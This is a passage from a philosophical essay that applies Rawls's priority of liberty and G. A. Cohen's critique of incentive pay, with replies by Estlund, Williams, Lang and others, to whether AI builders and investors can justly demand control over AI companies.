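On Rawls's view, the builders' argument fails if their control amounts to governing people. He wrote that an unequal liberty "cannot be exchanged for an improvement in economic well-being". In the 1981 lecture he gave the example of denying some groups an equal vote because they might use it to "block policies needed for economic efficiency and growth". He forbids this even if the people who lose the vote are the ones who get richer. So if control of AI meant that a few builders decided which laws everyone else lived under, making everyone else better off would not justify it.

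Rawls allowed exceptions for societies whose conditions don't yet permit the basic liberties to work. But he said the required level of economic development "need not be especially high", and he thought the United States had passed it long before 1981. These exceptions therefore hardly justify political inequality in the rich countries where companies now build AI.

Some writers on AI draw the same conclusion about the order of the principles. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* holds that efficiency cannot justify uses of AI that undermine basic rights. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) points out that a statistically fair automated decision system can still be unjust because it violates people's liberties. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) criticises an attempt to apply the difference principle to machine learning without first satisfying the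 principles that rank above it. These arguments concern how AI systems treat people, but it is just as easy to make the same mistake about who commands the systems. An incentive argument makes it by citing only the difference principle, which ranks third in Rawls's theory.

In addition to an equal right to vote, Rawls required that the political liberties have their "fair value", meaning that everyone has a roughly equal chance to hold office and influence political decisions, whatever their wealth. He guaranteed this only for the political liberties, partly because the political process has limited space. If rich people can buy most of the attention of parties and newspapers, other people get less of it. "Political power rapidly accumulates and becomes unequal", he wrote, and those who have it can use the law to keep it.

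Rawls's remedies include public funding for political parties and laws that keep property widely spread. In a 1990 preface, he wrote that a just economy must prevent "a small part of society from controlling the economy and indirectly political life itself". So a company can threaten political equality without giving anyone orders.

The fair-value requirement is a problem for large profit rights too. If a founder gives up all control of an AI company for a trillion dollars, the money may buy enough political influence to be unjust by itself. For a Rawlsian, paying builders generously is probably better than giving them control, but only if the payments stay small enough, or election law is strong enough, that the builders can't turn the money into political power.

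Positions of power must also be open. Rawls ruled out closing positions to certain groups even if everyone would benefit. The people kept out would lose not only the salary but also the chance to do a responsible job well, which he considered "one of the main forms of human good". He applied the same reasoning to Edmund Burke and G. W. F. Hegel, who had defended hereditary ruling classes as good for the whole of society. To satisfy Rawls, they would have had to show that ending hereditary privilege would leave the people below the ruling class with even fewer opportunities.

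Fair opportunity depends on people's real prospects as well as their legal rights. Founders can reply that the law lets anyone start an AI company, but few talented people can raise the money to train a leading AI system. The reply fails completely if the first transformative AI gives its builders lasting control, because people born twenty years later would have no chance to compete for that position, however talented they were.

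Rawls left one way to defend unequal political power. John Stuart Mill had proposed plural voting, which would give educated people extra votes, and Rawls compared this to passengers letting a captain steer because the captain knows more and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. Rawls thought that if rule by the wiser made everyone's other liberties more secure, "plural voting may be perfectly just". Builders could similarly argue that unless careful people control transformative AI, a dictator will, and nobody's liberties will survive.

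An argument of that kind at least has the right form, because it offers people more secure liberties in exchange for political power. But it depends on the builders wanting what everyone else wants, and builders who refuse to work without control give people a reason to doubt that they do. The more firmly they insist, the harder it is to trust them with control on these grounds.

### Is the priority of liberty too strict?

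Many people will think Rawls went too far in putting liberty first. If transformative AI could cure most cancers, someone with cancer might gladly give up their vote in exchange, and it seems harsh for a theory of justice to rule that out. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained in 1973 that Rawls had not properly explained why liberty should always come first, and Rawls's 1981 lecture was partly a reply.

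Rawls argued in the book that people in the original position would care little about gains above a satisfactory minimum, and so wouldn't risk their liberties to get them. This is plausible when the gain is a larger house, but much less so when it is another thirty years of life. His argument from religion holds up better. A person who doesn't know whether they belong to a minority faith can't sensibly gamble on the majority's goodwill, and would have the same reason to fear an AI builder with permanent power and unknown beliefs.

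The trade is also rarely as simple as giving up a vote to get a cure. As with premise 3, the comparison has to include getting the same cure somewhat later from people who asked for less. Anyone who rejects the priority of liberty but keeps the difference principle is also relying on the part of the theory that Rawls found harder to defend. In the 1990 preface, he said that the case for the difference principle was "less evident" than the case for the principles ranked above it.

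### Running a company or governing people

Whether the difference principle covers control of an AI company depends on whether Rawls's principles apply inside companies at all, which philosophers have debated for decades. Singer (2015) argues in *There Is No Rawlsian Theory of Corporate Governance* that they do not. Rawls's subject was the "basic structure" of society, its main political and economic institutions, and in Singer's view the corporation is not part of it. If Singer is right, the difference principle neither permits nor forbids a founder's board majority. Rawls's principles would not restrict builders' power inside the company, but builders could not use them to justify that power either.

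A reply to Singer, *Are Rawlsian Considerations of Corporate Governance Illiberal?* (2016), questions whether employees' ability to leave a company is the right test for leaving companies out. Rawls certainly thought that exit mattered. He said that people enter society by birth and leave it by death, but choose which associations to join. Mayer, in *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy*, uses a similar contrast to argue that workers have no moral right to elect their bosses. Workers agreed to work under their bosses, while most people never agreed to live under their government.

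Other Rawlsians want to give workers more say. *Basic Liberties, the Moral Powers and Workplace Democracy* (2018) rejects the argument that a say at work is itself a basic liberty, but argues for it instead on the ground that work without a say puts people's moral capacities at risk. Even if workers have such a claim, it is against their own employer, so it doesn't settle what an AI company owes to people who have never worked for it or bought anything from it.

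For those people, the most useful test of control is whether anyone subject to it can leave. A minority vote or a board majority at an ordinary AI company passes this test. Staff can resign, customers can switch to a competitor and shareholders can sell, so the difference principle may allow this kind of control if it helps the worst off. A veto over releases usually passes too, since companies routinely decide not to sell things. That would change if hospitals and power grids already depended on the company's systems and the veto holder could withhold a vital update.

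Giving builders extra weight in the goals of a superintelligent AI creates a political inequality, because nobody could move out of the AI's reach and it might shape everyone's life more than any law does. Perhaps a builder could have extra weight only in deciding how much private property they receive, which would be closer to income. But a general power to make one's own wishes count for more than other people's is the kind of inequality Rawls ruled out, whatever the economic return.

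One proposal goes to the opposite extreme. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an AI goal modelled on Rawls, in which the value of an outcome is the lowest value that any human gives it:

*u*(outcome) = min over all people *d* of *u*<sub>*d*</sub>(outcome)

If three people rate an outcome at 30, 14 and 9, its value is 9, the lowest rating. Builders would get no special weight, and their wishes would affect the result only when they were the least satisfied people alive. The work expresses doubt that this is politically realistic. The rule is also less Rawlsian than it looks, because Rawls measured primary goods rather than satisfaction and gave liberty priority. An AI with this goal might abolish elections if doing so pleased the least satisfied person.

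The power to set an AI's instructions is the hardest case. Whoever sets the instructions for one of several systems that people use to write letters is running a business, but if courts, police forces and most employers all use the same system, its instructions work much like laws. A person could refuse to use it and still lose a job or a court case because of how it behaves. *Corporate Institutions in a Weakened Welfare State* argues that as governments do less for their citizens, more corporate institutions should count as part of the basic structure. By the same reasoning, an AI company that took over work now done by governments would come under Rawls's principles even if its shares and board stayed the same.

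The same control rights can therefore be economic when a founder receives them and political ten years later. Rawls does not say exactly when this change happens, which is a good reason to be wary of control that never expires, such as Musk's extra votes at SpaceX. Shareholders might reasonably grant those votes for running a rocket company, then find that the company has become much more like a state.

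## G. A. Cohen's critique of incentive payments, and the replies

Rawls allowed talented people to earn more if they would otherwise do less for the worst off. Cohen asked why they would do less. If a founder could work for 24 units of pay but refuses to start for less than 30, the extra 6 is necessary only because the founder refuses, and Cohen thought other people could fairly ask the founder to explain the refusal. He raised the question in his 1991 lectures and developed it in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008).

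### The kidnapper's argument

Cohen assumed that the 1988 tax cut led talented people to produce more and made poor people better off. He then asked whether that argument would still justify the cut if a talented person made it to a poor person.

Cohen prepared the ground with an argument for paying a ransom:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper will not return this child unless the parents pay.
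3. So the parents should pay.

A police officer could decently present this argument to the parents. If the kidnapper presents it, the premises are still true and the conclusion still follows, but he ought to be ashamed of himself. The officer is reporting what somebody else will do, while the kidnapper is choosing to make premise 2 true. He could make it false by letting the child go, and he has no decent answer when the parents ask why he doesn't.

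Cohen then imagined a group of well-paid managers talking to low-paid workers and people who live on state benefits. The managers say that public policy should make the worst off better off, that they will work less if the top tax rate goes back to 60 per cent, and that their listeners will be poorer as a result. They conclude that the rate should stay where it is. A listener can point out that the managers would still be far richer than their listeners if they paid the higher tax and worked as hard as before, and ask why they won't do so. The managers can't answer that the inequality is necessary to help the poor, because their own unwillingness makes it necessary.

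Cohen's comparison of high earners to kidnappers requires only that both make a premise of their own argument true and so owe their listeners a justification for doing so. He didn't think high earners were as bad as kidnappers.

Cohen calls a justification of a policy comprehensive if the behaviour it predicts is itself justified. "We should pay them because they will walk out otherwise" may be a good reason to pay, but it is comprehensive only if they would be right to walk out. To check for this, Cohen proposed the interpersonal test. An argument passes if it still justifies the policy when any member of society presents it to any other. The incentive argument sounds fine when an economist explains it to a minister, but Cohen thought it failed the test because it no longer justifies the policy when a person who gets the money explains it to a person who doesn't.

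People who expect this kind of justification from one another form what Cohen called a justificatory community, whether or not they feel any warmth for each other. In the 1960s British governments shaped some of their economic policies to placate Swiss bankers, the so-called gnomes of Zurich, and nobody expected the bankers to justify themselves to British voters. Cohen thought that fellow citizens did owe each other such justification. In his own profession, people who wanted higher salaries warned that "academics will go abroad". Few of them said "we'll go abroad", because that would have invited the question of whether they should.

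Someone could reply that rich and poor people are not a community and need not be one. Cohen admitted that he had not defended his view of how far community ought to extend, so the lectures don't refute this reply. But the reply fits badly with the first premise of the incentive argument, that public policy should put the worst off first. A person who accepts that premise can't easily add that the worst off have no right to ask for an explanation.

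### Whether high earners have a choice

Unlike kidnappers, high earners may be unable to behave differently. A hard-driven executive might need expensive holidays to recover from the job. Cohen accepted that this might be partly true, but pointed out that executives could pay for such holidays out of what a 60 per cent tax would leave them. Or perhaps only the prospect of a great deal of money can keep people working that hard. Cohen attributed most of this to habit and to high earners' belief that they have a right to large rewards. Habits can change, and people who have chosen to argue without appealing to desert or entitlement can't then argue that they would lose motivation because they feel they deserve more.

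The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who commented on the lectures at Stanford, objected that some people may be unable to do their best work without unequal rewards, just as a runner may need a rival in the next lane to reach her fastest time and can't match it simply by deciding to. Cohen conceded that he had not ruled this out, and that egalitarians needed a realistic account of what would motivate people in an equal society. He believed such societies were possible on a small scale but didn't know whether a large one could last, which is a serious gap in his critique.

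Cohen noticed that Scheffler's runner wants to win, or to run well, rather than to earn money. People will make enormous efforts for reasons like these, which helps Cohen answer the claim that only high pay can draw out high performance. This point helps him less where the reward is control, because people may want control for its own sake or think they need it to do the work properly.

Another difference is that a kidnapper acting alone controls whether the child is returned, whereas one surgeon who cuts back her hours has almost no effect on the condition of the poor. Cohen answered that a member of a large gang of kidnappers could say much the same. The others would have held the child without him, but that doesn't justify his part in the kidnapping.

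Even when high earners do have a choice, Cohen thought they could sometimes justify working less. He distinguished these cases:

| Case | What high earners do if the tax rises | How they would live if they worked just as hard at the higher rate | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Work less | Still much better off than other people | They owe an explanation and don't have one |
| Special burden | Work less | Worse off than other people, because the work is so gruelling | The extra pay makes things more equal overall |
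| Bluff | Work as hard as before | Still much better off than other people | The factual premise is false |

Cohen aimed his critique only at the standard case. He accepted that an exhausted surgeon who would lead a miserable life on average pay can justify higher pay to a poor person who questions it. But he thought such people were uncommon, since jobs that call for talent are generally at least as satisfying as other jobs.

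High earners in the standard case might defend themselves by saying that the poor would do the same in their place. Cohen replied that neither side really knows this, and that it wouldn't prove much anyway. He argued that a slave need not be impressed when the master says that the slave, if born to slaveholders, would have kept slaves too.

### Two readings of "necessary"

The difference principle allows inequalities that are necessary to help the worst off, and Cohen distinguished a strict and a lax reading of "necessary". On the strict reading, an inequality is necessary only if the worst off would need it whatever anyone intended. On the lax reading, it is also necessary if they need it only because talented people insist on it. The strict reading allows extra pay for a surgeon's exhausting hours, and the lax reading also allows it for a surgeon who won't work for less.

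Cohen argued that anyone who sincerely believes in the difference principle has to adopt the strict reading. He imagined being a doctor who could get £40,000 a year for a hospital post, although about £15,000 would cover what the job requires and make up for its burdens. Taking £15,000 would leave £25,000 to spend on people who need it more. The doctor believes that inequalities are unjust if they leave the worst off with less than they could have, and is determined to act justly. Cohen couldn't see how such a person could ask for £40,000 "with a straight face".

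The doctor might say that it is the government's job to look after the poor, by taxing high salaries. Cohen's answer relied on Rawls's own account of a just society, in which citizens act from the principles of justice in their daily lives, not only when they vote. Rawls also compared the difference principle to fraternity in a family, whose members commonly don't want to gain unless doing so also helps the rest.

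Cohen tested the comparison on two brothers who live in New York, where one has a welfare level of 6 and the other 5. If they moved to Chicago, the levels would be 10 and 6, and in Boston they would be 8 and 7. Both would gain from moving to Chicago, but if the better-off brother proposes it when Boston is available, he shows little fraternity. Someone who cared most about the worse-off brother would pick Boston and, given enough options, would keep choosing ones that were better for that brother until the two were equal.

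Rawls wrote that the people who choose the principles have no grounds to complain about one another's motives. Cohen replied that this describes the original position, where Rawls makes people indifferent to each other to derive principles of justice from self-interest. In Cohen's view, it doesn't follow that citizens living under those principles can be just as indifferent.

Cohen thought that laws alone could not make a society just. He argued that it also needs an egalitarian ethos, a shared attitude that leads people to apply principles of justice to their own choices about work and pay, beyond what the law requires. People with this ethos would grow up learning not to hold out for as much as they could get. They would mostly follow this norm as they follow other manners, without having to think about the poor every time they took a job.

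Cohen nevertheless thought that an unjust society should often pay the incentives. If talented people really will stop working, he wrote, taking the money away would be "reckless". He cited the Bolshevik Nikolai Bukharin, who told Russia's richer peasants to enrich themselves. Cohen said he would have done the same, without calling it a demand of justice. He thought the lax difference principle was a sensible rule for limiting the damage that unjust people do, much as paying a ransom is sensible for parents. A government could therefore accept his whole critique and still keep the top tax rate at 40 per cent.

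That makes the critique less radical as a guide to policy than it first appears. It concerns what people may decently ask for, and society may still have good reason to give them more. But Cohen also thought the poor could reasonably refuse the deal. Strikers sometimes stay out longer than any pay rise could repay, because they don't want to cooperate with something they consider unfair.

### The Pareto argument

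A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Many people who care about equality feel it would be perverse to reject such a change. *The Pareto Argument for Inequality* (2009), first published in 1995, challenges a defence of inequality that starts from this thought. Cohen found the defence suggested in Rawls and developed further by the political philosopher Brian Barry.

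The defence begins with equal shares, because nobody deserves to be born talented and so talent gives nobody a basic claim to more. It then notes that everyone can do better than this if talented people work harder for extra pay, and concludes that it would be irrational to stay at equality. The numbers for equality and for incentives below are the ones from the earlier example of two equal groups, with one more arrangement added:

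| Arrangement | Talented group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, ordinary effort | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Incentive pay, extra effort | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Equal shares, extra effort | 22 | 22 | 44 |

Lang (2016), in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, explains that Cohen had two complaints about the move from equal shares to incentive pay. First, it brings back inequalities that depend on lucky talent, and avoiding those was the reason for starting with equality. Incentive pay might still be the best choice overall, but it would involve some injustice. Second, the defence of incentive pay leaves out the last row of the table, where the talented group does the same extra work and everyone shares the product equally. Everyone then has more than twice as much as at the start. This is physically possible, and it fails to happen only if the talented group won't work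 on those terms, which *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (2)* (2009), on the academic blog Crooked Timber, calls a "justice-denying choice".

The Pareto standard doesn't favor either incentive pay or equal shares of the larger total. The talented group would lose 8 if the split changed from 30 and 14 to 22 each, and everyone else would lose 8 if it changed back. So a defender of incentives needs some other reason to prefer them. Rawls's description of the difference principle as a principle of mutual benefit doesn't provide one, even if it means that talented people must get something for their trouble, because they go from 10 to 22 in the last row.

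Extra work is usually a burden. If it is tiring enough to offset 4 units of income, equal shares would be 24 for the talented group and 20 for everyone else, which leaves both groups with the equivalent of 20. Cohen could accept that, because the additional 4 compensates for the burden.

Cohen has a harder time explaining how people would know which work to do. They can learn from high pay where employers are short of workers, and if every job paid the same, someone with an egalitarian ethos might want to be useful but not know how. In a 1981 book, the political theorist Joseph Carens proposed that employers keep paying market wages and that the government then tax everyone's income down to the same level. People would seek the highest pre-tax wage out of a sense of duty, since they could use it to judge where their work was worth most. Cohen thought the book had substantial flaws but called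 it "profound and pioneering".

Training raises a similar difficulty. A surgeon who is now very highly paid could operate for less, but she might never have spent ten years learning to operate if surgeons had earned the same as everyone else. To get the equal shares in the last row, Cohen needs the ethos to influence eighteen-year-olds choosing a course of study, as well as adults who already have the skill. Plenty of students already choose nursing or teaching over better-paid careers, so this isn't absurd, but it demands more than his examples of doctors and managers suggest.

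### Whether justice applies only to institutions

Rawlsians can object that Cohen misapplies the difference principle, which Rawls wrote to assess the basic structure of society, not to judge what salary a doctor accepts. On this view, a doctor who obeys just laws, including tax laws, has done all that justice requires.

Rawls had a practical reason for drawing the line there. Millions of separate bargains, each fair, can add up to an unfair result that nobody intended or noticed. A parent writing a will can't work out how it will combine with everyone else's to affect the next generation. An inheritance tax can deal with the combined effect, so the parent can leave her money to whomever she likes.

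Cohen replied in a 1997 article, which later became the chapter discussed in Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)* (2009). Rawls had said that institutions matter so much because they profoundly affect people's lives. Cohen argued that if the basic structure includes only laws the state enforces, Rawls has no good reason to stop there, because choices the law leaves open can have equally profound effects. For example, a country can give wives and husbands identical legal rights while custom leaves the wives with nearly all the housework. If the basic structure also includes informal institutions such as the family, he argued, then it consists partly of how people choose to behave, and the principles of justice must apply to those choices.

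This reply works best if "profound effects" were Rawls's only reason for focusing on the basic structure. A defender can say that Rawls was looking for whatever keeps the background conditions of people's bargains fair over many generations, and that only institutions can do this. Then a choice might affect people's lives deeply and still fall outside the basic structure. Scheffler (2006), in *Is the Basic Structure Basic?*, defended Rawls's focus on institutions but denied that this focus gives people permission to pursue their own interests without restraint.

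If so, the focus on institutions doesn't help Cohen's managers much. Even if the word "unjust" applies only to laws and institutions, the people listening to the managers can still ask why they would work less at the higher tax rate, and saying that the law allows it doesn't answer the question. Rawlsians may therefore have a good case against Cohen's claim that the managers are acting unjustly, but the interpersonal test doesn't depend on calling them unjust.

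### The personal prerogative

Cohen made a concession that supports a more damaging reply. He accepted that people have a personal prerogative, a moral permission to give their own interests somewhat more weight than those of others, even when this leaves the badly off worse off than they need to be. He denied only that this prerogative could justify anything like the gap between luxury and want in Britain in 1991.

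But as Estlund (1998) pointed out in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, that is the wrong comparison, because Rawls wasn't defending Britain in 1991. The relevant comparison is between the inequality the prerogative would allow in a society that already satisfied the difference principle and the inequality pure selfishness would produce there.

Estlund also argued that if Cohen lets people sometimes put themselves ahead of the worst off, he must let them do the same for their friends and families. People can also have moral duties that outweigh their duty to the worst off. For example, if you carelessly drive over your rich neighbour's garden, you should spend your evenings repairing it, even if you could do more for the poor in that time. People may also pursue some moral aims that matter less than helping the worst off, since it would be odd to forbid those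 while permitting self-interest.

In Estlund's main example, two brothers share their family home. Paul earns $30,000 a year from a small restaurant and enjoys the work. Peter keeps house for them both, which he finds tolerable but burdensome, and wishes he could be a musician. Paul dreams of becoming a doctor in a poor area, and he would happily do it for about $30,000 if he had only himself to think of. But it seems unfair to him to move to work he would like even more while Peter goes on doing the chores. Paul would need to earn $100,000 a year for both brothers to follow their dreams, so he won't become a doctor for less.

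If Cohen rejects Paul's reason, he is telling Paul to neglect his own brother for the sake of fraternity. If he accepts it, even a society of decent people may need unequal pay to recruit doctors. Estlund gives similar examples. Mary wants enough money to send her children to college. Carl will take the more productive job only if it pays enough for a carer, so that his ageing mother can stay in her own home.

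This defeats Cohen's claim that a just society would need no incentives apart from compensation for burdens. Yet the people in these examples do rather well on the interpersonal test. If a poor patient asks Paul why he wants $100,000, he can tell the patient about Peter, and the patient may well find that a good reason. The same reason would not support a demand for $1 million, because the two plans cost roughly $100,000.

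Moral aims don't always have limits like that. A talented person might refuse to work for less than a billion dollars because she wants to give it all to a cause she believes in, and she could put every dollar to use. Estlund says that people may pursue such aims only within bounds, but admits that the bounds are hard to specify and thinks reasonable citizens may never agree on them. A poor person could fairly ask why the money should go to the talented person's favourite cause.

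Estlund agreed with Cohen that a just society needs an ethos that condemns unrestrained selfishness. But he objected that the difference principle, even with such an ethos, is not very egalitarian, and he suggested that Rawls's guarantee of fair political influence might limit inequality more strictly.

Cohen had anticipated some of this in the lectures, where he said that one could combine the strict difference principle with a personal prerogative, but that the result would be a new principle and would not support the lax reading. For instance, a fair balance between a doctor's interests and other people's might let her keep £25,000, while the best available tax system leaves her with £35,000. By her own standard she should not ask for the extra £10,000, although the lax reading lets her have it. Cohen seems right that the prerogative justifies some incentive pay, but not as much as a person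 can get in the market.

Most of us would also sympathise with a doctor who accepts a modest salary while her colleagues all get rich. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009) raises the worry that this may be too much to ask of one person. Cohen replied that he was describing a society in which people like her all accept similar pay, so nobody has to make an exceptional sacrifice. That is a fair answer about an ideal society, but it means that less is required of people under the critique in actual societies, where hardly anyone with the same talents accepts less than they could earn.

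### Whether anyone can check an ethos

In 1998 the philosopher Andrew Williams defended Rawls by appealing to publicity. He argued that principles of justice should consist of rules that people can see each other following. Everyone can find out what the tax law requires, and the authorities can usually find out who has paid. But an egalitarian ethos tells people to accept modest pay unless their work is specially burdensome or their prerogative allows them more. Others can hardly tell whether a colleague who asks for a raise is exhausted or greedy, and often the colleague doesn't know either.

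Estlund's examples make this problem worse. To judge whether Paul is asking for too much, his neighbours would have to know how unhappy Peter is, what music lessons cost, and whether Paul would really spend the money on them. The more good reasons there are for extra pay, the easier it is for people with bad reasons to pretend they have good ones.

Cohen answered Williams at length in his book. He denied that justice has to consist of rules precise enough to check. During the Second World War, people in Britain expected each other to do their bit. Nobody could have said exactly how much that was, but they had a fair idea of who was doing it. Cohen also thought justice requires people not to be racist in their private dealings, which is often impossible to verify.

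Cohen's answer seems convincing as a claim about what justice is, since we don't usually think a duty disappears because others can't tell whether we have fulfilled it. But Williams's argument still matters for whether the ethos could survive. People who suspect that everyone else is cheating tend to stop making sacrifices themselves, and in wartime a common enemy kept that suspicion down. So a society may have to rely mainly on taxes and enforceable rules, even if its members owe each other more than those rules can require.

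### Freedom to choose one's work

Cohen's ethos might also seem to leave talented people with too little freedom. Lang discusses an example of Cohen's about a woman called Sarah, who ranks her options like this:

1. Work as a doctor for £50,000 a year.
2. Work as a gardener for £20,000.
3. Work as a doctor for £20,000.

An equal salary would be £20,000, and Sarah would do far more good as a doctor than as a gardener. If society pays her £50,000, it gets a doctor but loses equality. If it pays £20,000 for either job and lets her choose, it keeps equality but gets a gardener. Ordering her to work as a doctor for £20,000 would secure both, but she would lose the freedom to choose her job. So it seems that society can't have equality, efficiency and free choice of occupation all at once.

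Cohen thought they could, as long as Sarah decides for herself that she ought to be a doctor for £20,000. Nobody forces her, and people don't become unfree by doing what they believe is right. The ban on murder also restricts what we may do, and nobody objects to it for that reason.

Lang replies that this assumes what Cohen has to prove. The ban on murder is beyond doubt, but people disagree about whether Sarah has a duty to accept equal pay for work she likes less. One good reason to doubt it is that such a duty would take over so much of her life. Lang compares it to a supposed duty not to have sex before marriage. That duty is implausible partly because it interferes with something adults should decide for themselves, and it would be no defence to say that believers obey it freely.

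Douglas MacKay made a related argument in *Economics and Philosophy* in 2016. He held that citizens of a Rawlsian society can justify a wide range of incentive inequalities to each other, because they have a right to choose their occupation and justice permits them to exercise it for their own reasons. This reply accepts Cohen's standard that people must be able to justify such inequalities to each other. When a poor person asks Sarah why she won't be a doctor for £20,000, she can say that it is her working life and she would rather be a gardener.

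That is a better answer than any Cohen's managers could give, and a good one. Most people spend much of their adult lives at work, and it would be harsh to tell them they had no right to prefer one kind of work to another. Cohen can reply that poor people seldom have so much choice, and that Sarah would not be miserable as a doctor. Those points give her preference less weight, but they don't make it illegitimate.

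The right to choose an occupation protects only part of Sarah's pay, though. Suppose that £32,000 is the least that would bring her into medicine. Her love of gardening may justify the £12,000 above an equal salary, but not the remaining £18,000, because she would be a doctor without that extra money. The £18,000 is rent, which the incentive argument never covered. Sarah's answer also doesn't help people who, like the managers, already have the job they like best and are threatening to do less of it.

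### Demands and offers

Some defenders of incentives accept Cohen's ideal of community and argue that unequal pay is compatible with it. In *Incentives, offers and community* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2017), Harrison Frye distinguished payments a person demands from payments others offer. The managers in Cohen's example demand low taxes by announcing what they will do otherwise. But a community can also decide, without being threatened, that it would like a person to do more and is willing to pay for it.

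A hypothetical village has no practising doctor, but a retired one lives there and has told nobody that she would work again for a price. The villagers, most of whom have less money than she has, offer her a good salary to run a clinic, and she agrees. Nothing here resembles kidnapping. The villagers have treated her as someone with plans of her own, and she has given up some of those plans. If a villager later asks why she earns so much, she can say that the villagers proposed the arrangement and that she was glad to help.

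Cohen could ask her whether she would have run the clinic for less. If she would have, the salary wasn't needed as an incentive and she could give some of it back. If she wouldn't, the villagers can still ask why not. Her best answers are that she had earned her retirement or that she is entitled to some say over how she spends her time. The first is an argument from desert, and the second appeals again to the personal prerogative or to Sarah's freedom. So the villagers' offer doesn't justify the inequality by itself. It matters because people can accept an incentive without threatening those who pay it, which Cohen's comparison with the kidnapper tends to hide.

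It also matters who first raises the subject of incentives, and that is easy to disguise. A person with rare skills can let others know that she is unhappy and wait for an offer. If everyone understands that she will leave without one, this differs from a demand mostly in being more polite.

Cohen was therefore too strict about what a just society would pay. Some of its members would turn down valuable work for the sake of a brother or a garden, and the society could reasonably pay them more to take it. His criticism of the managers is stronger, because they like their jobs, are already much better off than their listeners, and can give no reason for working less except that they would prefer more money. None of the arguments from Estlund, Williams, Lang, MacKay or Frye gives these managers a good answer to Cohen.

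## Cohen's test applied to people who build AI

The managers in Cohen's example had only their own work to withhold. An AI company also needs huge sums of other people's money, and Cohen left returns on capital out of his lectures. One can still apply the interpersonal test to investors, who have some good answers that the managers lacked but can't use workers' best answer.

### Extending the test to investors

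Suppose the manager of a teachers' pension fund tells an AI company that the fund won't invest without two seats on the board. A hospital cleaner, who might one day need a medicine that the AI discovers, asks the manager why it won't. The manager has a good answer, because she can say that the money belongs to 200,000 teachers and that she has a duty to look after it. Like Paul, who wanted a doctor's pay partly so that his brother could stop keeping house, she is holding out for the sake of people she has obligations to.

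But her duty is to earn the teachers a decent return without reckless risks. Like the risk of hold-up, that duty may justify board seats but not a say in whose wishes the AI serves, because the teachers weren't saving to get one.

The cleaner could then ask the teachers the same question. Many of them are hardly richer than he is and can't afford to lose their pensions, so they have a good answer too. A billionaire who invests his own fortune couldn't give that answer.

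Money is also easier to replace than talent. If a brilliant engineer refuses to work, perhaps nobody else can do the job, but if a saver refuses to invest, another saver's money or a government's would serve just as well. An investor's demand for control therefore makes premise 2 true only if nearly everyone else with enough money makes the same demand. That is more likely when a company needs $100 billion at once, since few institutions can supply so much.

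Sarah's best defence for preferring gardening to medicine was the freedom to choose one's work, but that freedom gives investors little defence. A reluctant doctor spends her days practising medicine, whereas someone who invests in AI on worse terms than she would like keeps her career and her free time. *Freeing People, Restricting Capital* similarly argues that the case for stopping skilled workers from emigrating is much weaker than the case for stopping investors from moving their money abroad.

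Investors can fairly say that they take risks. Someone who may lose her savings bears a burden, and Cohen did not object to extra pay for burdens. But the chance of making more money is what compensates for the risk of losing it, so this argument mainly supports profit rights. It supports control only where control makes the loss less likely.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano comes close to extending Cohen's critique to capital. In *The Uneasy Relationship Between Democracy and Capital* (2010), he argues that private firms must cooperate with the aims of a democratic assembly even when this costs them some profit, and that obeying the law is not enough. He accepts that this duty has limits. He thinks owners can undermine equality through their willingness to use their greater power, not just by having it. By the same reasoning, investors who would abandon an AI company because an elected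 government wanted some say in its decisions would owe citizens an explanation.

### The power to withhold investment

Christiano was responding partly to an older argument in political science. In a 1977 book, Charles Lindblom described what he called the privileged position of business. Farrelly's *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007) summarises a later article, in which Lindblom argued that governments cannot compel people to invest or hire, so they must induce them. A reform that investors dislike leads to unemployment and slower growth, even if nobody means to punish the government. Lindblom concluded that no market society can be fully democratic, although he also observed that democracies had only ever arisen alongside markets. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the idea to Musk's dealings with the government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened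 a factory.

France is a well-known example. François Mitterrand's government took office in 1981 with an ambitious left-wing programme and then reversed much of it. According to Jaarte's *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, capital flight played a central part in the reversal.

But investors may have less power than this suggests. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to test the claim that every government under capitalism must protect the owners of wealth. They found that once the right taxes and transfers are in place, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued investment. However, a policy that would not reduce investment once in force can still reduce it while investors wait for it to take effect.

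Suppose a government announces that, starting in two years, nobody may keep permanent majority control of a leading AI company, and investment falls at once. That could happen even if investors would willingly invest once the rule was settled, so founders could not cite the fall as proof that nobody will invest without control. Przeworski and Wallerstein modelled income, not control, so their result is only suggestive here. Still, it is a good reason to give more weight to what investors do under settled rules than to how they react to an announcement.

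It is also hard to know whom to ask for an explanation when hundreds of investors decide separately. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* (Young, Banerjee and Schwartz, 2018) distinguishes a conscious "capital strike", in which businesses withhold investment and demand new policies, from cases where the mere hint of falling business confidence is enough to change policy. Somebody makes the demand in a strike and can defend it, but when confidence falls, each investor can truthfully say that accepting less would have changed nothing.

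Jaarte thinks investors can dominate people even then. In his example, Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, upstream from Bart, a fisherman. Waste from one plant is harmless, but waste from both would poison the fish. Without consulting each other, Alice and Andy each tell Bart that they will hold back waste only if he covers their disposal costs of $1,000 a month. Bart has to pay one of them, although neither alone could force him to pay. Jaarte calls people who behave alike without acting together a diffuse collective, and argues that Alice and Andy dominate Bart as such a collective, whether or not anyone is to blame.

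The political theorist Chiara Cordelli argues in *Who Controls the Future?* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that investors do not dominate people, because domination requires an identifiable superior and investors share no plan. She thinks private investment instead wrongs people by leaving them in a future that they did not make together and cannot endorse. She proposes democratic planning of investment.

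The dispute about scattered investors matters less once a founder holds most of the votes. An identifiable person is then in charge, so Cordelli's reason for denying domination no longer applies, and the cleaner can put his question to that person.

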